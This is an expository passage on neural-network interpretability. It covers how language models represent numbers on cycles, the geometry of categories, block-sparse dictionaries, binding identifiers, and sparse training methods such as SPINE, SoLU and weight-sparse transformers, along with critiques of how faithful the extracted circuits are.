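This code suits addition because the angles simply add up. In every row, the angles for 37 and 25 add up to the angle for 62, once we subtract any full turn. The cycles don't need to pass information to one another, whereas a code with a separate circle for each digit has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. In a binary code, adding 1 to 63 changes all seven bits. If a network holds the cosine and sine of two angles *a* and *b*, it can compute the cosine of their sum as

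cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

and a similar formula gives the sine.

The cycle of 100 alone could identify every number, but 37 and 38 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. On a circle of radius 1, that is a distance of 0.06, which a small error could hide. The distance is 0.62 on the cycle of 10 and 2 on the cycle of 2. The short cycles therefore help separate neighbouring numbers, while the long one separates 37 from 47.

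The code needs only seven coordinates to cover a hundred numbers, two for each cycle except the cycle of 2, which needs one. But a unit that responds to the remainder 2 on the cycle of 5 is active for numbers such as 2, 7, 12, 37 and 62, which look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the cycle. A unit that mixes several cycles is even harder to recognize. Once researchers know the cycles, they can find the plane for each one and read the remainder from the angle.

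Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the code by activation patching. They copied GPT-J's activations for 37 from a problem such as 37 + 25 into one with a different first number, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer 62. They compared the real activations with three reconstructions: one from the line and cycles, one from the nine directions in which the activations vary most, and one from powers of the number (*a*, *a*² and so on):

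| Task | Real activations | Line and cycles | Nine main directions | Powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The cycles preserve most of what GPT-J uses for addition and subtraction. Removing them from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. A version fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain why the fit works. For division, multiplication and the equation, the nine main directions worked better than the cycles, which suggests that the activations also contain something the cycles don't capture.

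Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the positions through GPT-J. Middle layers copy the positions of both numbers to the end of the problem and produce the position of the sum, which later layers turn into an answer. They suspected the network uses formulas like the one for the cosine but couldn't isolate this step.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B also uses the number cycles for calendar questions. They confirmed that it represents the names of months and weekdays on circles. But when asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February.

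They showed this by moving intermediate results between prompts. They copied the result for "six months after August" from the middle of the network into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60 percent of such copies, the model answered with the expected sum, here 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with the name of a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers when copied, although the answer to both is September. In the opposite direction, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer "February". Copies in this direction succeeded at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

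The model often computes the correct sum even when its final answer is wrong. For month questions it had failed, such as "twenty months after October", the copied result was still the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of tests. So the later conversion of the sum into a month probably causes many of the errors.

The addition happens mainly in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 important neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer's total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 percent. Each of the 28 follows a single cycle of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons that separate odd from even sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

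One neuron in the cycle of 10 responds in the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seventeen hours after 16:00" and "seven months after June". All three add a number ending in 7 to a number ending in 6 (June is month 6), which explains why the neuron looks polysemantic. A neuron in the cycle of 5 multiplies two signals, one that is strong if the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00, and one that is strong if the number of hours to add is 1, 6 or 11. About 17 of the 28 neurons combine the two numbers like this in calendar and clock questions. The cosine formula also needs products, so these neurons may perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate.

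These results revise the earlier account of the weekday and month circles. The circles encode which day or month the question names, but Llama-3.1-8B counts using number cycles. Feucht and colleagues couldn't find a circle for the answer at the point where the model adds. That circle appeared only a few layers later. They studied one model and didn't work out how it converts a sum back into a month.

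### Simplices and hierarchies

Categories such as mammal, bird and fish have no natural order. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that language models represent such categories as the corners of a *simplex* (a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four). They also claimed that the direction that distinguishes mammals from animals in general is at right angles to the direction for "animal".

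For example, a model could encode "animal" as (2, 0, 0), "mammal" as (2, 1, 0), "bird" as (2, −0.5, 0.87) and "fish" as (2, −0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate marks all four as animals, and the other two place mammal, bird and fish at the corners of a triangle, which is a simplex with three corners. This is close to a local code, since the one-hot patterns 100, 010 and 001 also form a triangle. A simplex saves only one dimension compared with a one-hot code, and a linear readout can select any group of its corners. Simplices therefore fit the idea that each category has its own direction.

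Park and colleagues tested both claims for 957 WordNet concepts, using the vectors with which the Gemma model scores possible next words. They first applied *whitening*, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that whitening and the large number of dimensions produce simplices and right angles almost automatically. They found both when they ran the same analysis on five categories of randomly chosen things, and again for real categories in a model with random, untrained vectors.

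Suppose whitening has made the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running" perpendicular to each other, each with length 1, and we treat the three words as a category whose vector is their average. The dot product of "dog" with the average is 1/3, and so is the dot product of the average with itself. The difference between "dog" and the category's vector is therefore perpendicular to the category's vector, even though the category is meaningless.

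In a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the criticism, one of the original authors accepted that the first experiments lacked good comparisons and described new ones. Shuffling the words among the vectors still gave right angles, as in the example, because the words in the smaller category also belonged to the larger one. When the researchers estimated the two categories from different words, the right angles disappeared for shuffled words but remained for unshuffled ones. Words for mammals therefore share a component with other animal words that weren't used to estimate the mammal vector, which chance doesn't explain.

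The evidence is therefore better for hierarchies than for simplices. Almost any four points in a space with thousands of dimensions form some kind of tetrahedron, so we learn little about a model by finding one. The reply also conceded that real words are somewhat scattered around the corners.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports similar shapes for languages. Three Germanic languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to the direction for the Germanic family. The paper uses the same whitened geometry, so it needs the same controls. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) connects simplices with neural collapse, which makes the classes of an image classifier equally far apart. It also describes work that extends this theory to predicting the next word. Training could therefore produce real simplices,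 but detecting them requires a test that random categories fail.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

Engels and colleagues had to group dictionary entries after training, whereas *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds the groups into the dictionary from the start. Its *block-sparse featurizers* are autoencoders whose directions come in blocks of, say, three. One version applies the TopK rule to whole blocks, ranked by their overall activation. Within an active block, each activation can take any positive or negative value. The code therefore records which features are present and where each one lies within its own small space.

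The first test used artificial data made by adding together known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The block-sparse featurizers reproduced 93 to 97 percent of the variation in each shape, compared with 53 percent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which divided the shapes among many entries.

Blocks can also shorten the description of the activations, because one block number replaces several entry numbers. Choosing 20 blocks out of 10,000 takes about 205 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 60 directions separately from 30,000 takes about 620 bits. Larger blocks need more bits to state the position inside each one, so an intermediate block size gives the shortest description. For the image model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found the shortest descriptions with two to four dimensions per block. When they allowed 16 dimensions, the average block used about three.

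They also revisited the image classifier InceptionV1, which has well-known neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations. An ordinary autoencoder divides the orientations among many entries, but a single block covered all of them and arranged them in a loop. About 59 percent of the variation in this block repeated every full turn of the curve, 18 percent every half turn and 12 percent every third of a turn. The model seems to represent orientation on several cycles at once, as language models do with numbers.

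To interpret a block, a reader needs a name for it and a map of the positions within it. The block's overall activation shows how strongly the feature is present, as with an ordinary entry, but its individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating them inside the block gives an equally good code. For curves, this is easier than naming dozens of entries, but the bit counts don't show whether it is easier for most features. The bit counts also come from an image model, so the best block size for language models could be different.

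### Identifiers that link words

When a language model reads about a red circle and a blue square, it produces separate activations at each word, so they don't merge into one ambiguous sum. The model still has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. The survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes work by Feng and Steinhardt (2023) suggesting that some language models do this by giving each colour and its shape a shared identifier.

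An identifier is a vector shared by words that belong together. In a text that pairs "red" with "circle" and "blue" with "square", one part of the activations at "red" is nearly the same as the corresponding part at "circle", while "blue" and "square" share a different vector. These vectors don't describe colours or shapes, so in another text "red" and "square" could share the vector that linked "blue" and "square" before. The only structure Feng and Steinhardt report among the vectors is that two words are more likely to belong together if their vectors are close.

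This is a problem for any method that looks for features by asking what activates them. A dictionary entry for part of an identifier could be active on a random collection of words across many texts, so no name would fit it. A probe at one word could also fail, because the information lies in the match between two words. The dense autoencoder entries whose meaning seemed to change from text to text behave much as identifiers would. An unreadable entry may have a simple function that a researcher can see only by comparing words. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between the activations at two words.

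Other ways of linking words could give one concept several directions. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to the current one, after transforming it so that the two don't get mixed up. "Toxic" then has one direction for the current word and another for the previous word. This doubles the number of features, and both versions may appear under the same name in an autoencoder's list of features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these *echo features*. If a probe finds one version but the model's next word depends more on the other, removing the direction the probe found could have little effect.

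They describe these arguments as conjectural. They point to a published dictionary that has separate entries for prepositions in scientific texts and in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. Either echoes or ordinary feature splitting could explain this. A stronger test would look for a single transformation that turns many entries into their apparent duplicates. Splitting alone would be unlikely to produce such a transformation.

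## Training networks to use sparser codes

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations after training. A designer can instead train the model itself to be sparse, so that people examine the same units the model computes with. This avoids reconstruction error, but the model may perform worse. The relevant measures are how many units people can interpret, how much performance the model loses, and how large a *circuit* is, meaning the part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. Few studies report all three.

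### Finding the odd word out

Some of the earliest tests with human readers used word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In the *word intrusion* task, people see the four words with the highest values on one unit, mixed with a fifth word that has a low value, and try to pick out the fifth. An intruder such as "software" is obvious among "rugged", "mountainous", "scenic" and "wooded", but not among "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational".

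*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used this task to compare dense and sparse vectors. The researchers trained an autoencoder to convert two widely used sets of dense vectors, GloVe and word2vec, from 300 units each to 1,000 activations between 0 and 1. One penalty limits each unit's average activation. A unit could still average 0.5 by being half on for every word, so a second penalty, *z*(1 − *z*) for an activation *z*, pushes activations towards 0 or 1. SPINE is an early sparse autoencoder, and its code is close to binary.

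They tested 300 units of each kind, with three paid workers per question, and took the majority answer. They also tested an earlier sparse method with 1,000 units:

| | Original | Earlier sparse method | SPINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe: intruder found | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| GloVe: all three workers agreed | 22% | 21% | 47% |
| word2vec: intruder found | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |
| word2vec: all three workers agreed | 18% | 28% | 48% |

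Random guessing would find 20 percent of intruders, so the dense units were almost unreadable. But at least two workers chose the same word on 76 percent of the GloVe questions, compared with 52 percent expected from independent guessing. So on more than half of these questions, most of the workers agreed on a wrong word. People can apparently see a pattern in a unit's top words that has nothing to do with the unit.

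The earlier method's low scores suggest that sparsity alone doesn't make units readable. However, the comparison favours SPINE, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned it using an automatic measure of how well a unit's top words fit together, but ran the earlier method with its recommended settings.

SPINE's vectors did better than the original GloVe vectors on six of seven language tasks and better than word2vec on three. Part of the gain may come from giving the classifiers 1,000 inputs instead of 300. With 2,000 or more units, the vectors became easier to read but did much worse on the tasks.

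Later studies varied the test. *Word Equations* (2020) labeled each unit and found that people spotted more intruders when shown the label. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) repeated the test with French words, and SPINE scored about as well as a newer method with 4,708 units. But the test covers only the four words that activate a unit most, not those that activate it weakly.

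### Neurons that suppress one another

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the language model itself. They replaced the function that each feedforward layer applies to its neurons with

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1. Each value is multiplied by its share, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. If one of four neurons has the value 4 and the others have 0, it keeps a value of about 3.8. If all four have the value 1, each drops to 0.25. This encourages the network to represent a feature with one neuron instead of spreading it over several.

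Elhage and colleagues judged the neurons themselves, without knowing which model each one came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated it and took one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. They did this for 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and five ordinary models. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of the neurons were readable in the SoLU models, compared with about 35 percent in the ordinary ones. At the largest size, 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 42 percent for SoLU and 33 percent for the ordinary model, a difference of about five neurons that could be due to chance.

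SoLU alone reduced performance as much as making the model 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost performance by adding *layer normalization*, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard overall size. The final models performed like ordinary models whose size was within 5 percent of theirs.

But the rescaling also strengthens patterns that SoLU had suppressed. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after normalization than before. The sorting was informal, and the author knew which examples came from which stage. Still, the result suggests that the network continued to store features across several neurons, in activations too small for the readers to notice. The readers had also judged the neurons before normalization,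 but the rest of the network receives the normalized values.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their test, because it too covers only strong activations. They didn't measure the size of circuits.

### Do networks need selective units?

Another way to change a network's code is to reward or penalize units that respond mainly to one class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did this with image classifiers. They measured each unit's *class selectivity* as

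(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*)

where *a* is its average activation for the class that activates it most and *b* is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They added the average score to the training objective with an adjustable weight, which could be positive or negative.

Reducing selectivity did little harm and sometimes helped. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the selectivity penalty. On CIFAR-10, another network lost only about two percentage points when its average selectivity fell to a twentieth of its normal level. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, and the strongest reward for selectivity reduced it to about 25 percent on Tiny ImageNet.

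A network could make its individual units less selective just by rotating its code, so Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. These sums became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity changed little. A second comparison, which ignores rotations, showed that the penalty had changed the code in other ways too.

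So these networks didn't need the class-selective units that they normally learn. They may still need readable units, because a unit can be readable without being class-selective. For example, a unit that responds to stripes is active for both tigers and zebras, so it is less selective than a tiger unit but just as easy to name. Leavitt and Morcos didn't test whether people could name the units. Also, having to represent several items at once may push networks towards selective units, but their networks had to identify only one class per picture.

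### Removing most of the connections

A readable neuron is only part of an explanation, because it may have thousands of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI with most of these connections removed. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

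With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few *channels*, the coordinates through which layers pass information to one another. Spreading a concept over many channels uses up connections, so training favors concentrating it in a few.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained the models on Python code, then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a program. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable contains a set or a string.

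To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest group of *nodes* that could still do it:

1. They gave every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel.
2. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training text.
3. They trained the switches to minimize a combination of the error on the task and the number of nodes left on, without changing the model's weights.
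4. They kept the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86 percent.

A circuit's size here is its number of *edges*, the nonzero weights between its nodes. At equal loss on ordinary text, a sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of a dense model's.

Part of this difference follows from the definition. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, whether or not each one matters, while a sparse model could have ten. But the sparse circuits were also important to the model, since switching off a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task even with the rest of the network intact.

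### What the circuits look like

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the kind of closing mark. The two neurons form a short compositional code for the presence and type of a quotation mark.

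A second circuit determines whether to close one list or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 50 give only 0.04, less than a single bracket among 10. As expected, the model often failed to close both brackets after a long nested list. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

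Gao, Rajaram and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. The main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 edges in the whole network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. This circuit would therefore be hard to find without knowing the task.

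The evidence that units are readable is weaker than the evidence that circuits are small. There was no blinded test of the nodes like the one for SoLU. Some nodes in the quotation circuit have one clear meaning across all the training text, but others don't. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

Many nodes also aren't simple yes/no features. One node in the bracket task has three meaningful values, for outside a list, inside one list and inside two. When Gao, Rajaram and colleagues allowed each node in a circuit only two values, the circuits still worked for many tasks, but the results varied a lot. Keeping more weights generally made the nodes easier to reduce to two values but made the circuits larger, so the model with the smallest circuits may not have the nodes that work best as binary features.

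### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Current AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On one common chip, the circuits for solid blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues expect that even special hardware couldn't eliminate the difference.

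At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge.

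Since sparse models are unlikely to match the most capable dense ones, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single" and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. These are two selected examples on a small dense model, so they don't show how much of a dense model could be explained this way.

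### Do the circuits show what the model does?

A circuit can do a task differently from the full model. The search trains the switches to get the right answers, so it could find a shortcut that works when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average but that the full model doesn't use.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that their test is incomplete. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with values it took on other text, instead of with its average. In early experiments, this test was much harder for the circuits to pass. Another strict requirement is that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, which the circuits met for only some tasks.

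In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results on models trained on simple stories. One task was to choose the right pronoun for a person, using ten common names. Drori also presented four lines of evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's computations. If this is right, a small circuit may be easy to read but still explain the model poorly.

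*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined whether single weights have explanations. In sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights did, far more than in dense models, and the zero weights need no explanation. However, the same weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so explaining weights one at a time doesn't necessarily explain a behaviour.

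Redundancy makes circuits hard to judge, too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 individual predictions by a small model trained on children's stories. With 20 neurons, 14 of the circuits reproduced at least 95 percent of the full model's probability for the right word. Removing those 20 neurons reduced that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 of the 16 cases. For some words, the circuit was enough to produce the answer, but the model could also produce it by another route. The model was at least 80 percent confident in all 16 predictions, and a circuit for one prediction may not explain others of the same kind.

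*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained dense and sparse models with several random starting points and different amounts of sparsity. The conclusions about circuits depended on the extraction and comparison methods, so a factor of 16 should not be read as a fixed property of sparse models.

The stage at which weights are removed also matters. Deleting weights from a trained model takes much less computation than training a sparse one, and often reduces accuracy only slightly. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned trained vision transformers and compared circuits from the pruned and unpruned models that reproduced their own models equally well. After pruning, the weights connected neurons in more clearly separated groups, but the circuits for recognizing each class were no smaller and overlapped as much as before. The comparison with OpenAI's results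 is indirect because the models and tasks differ, but a network may need to learn under the sparsity constraint from early in training to develop small circuits.
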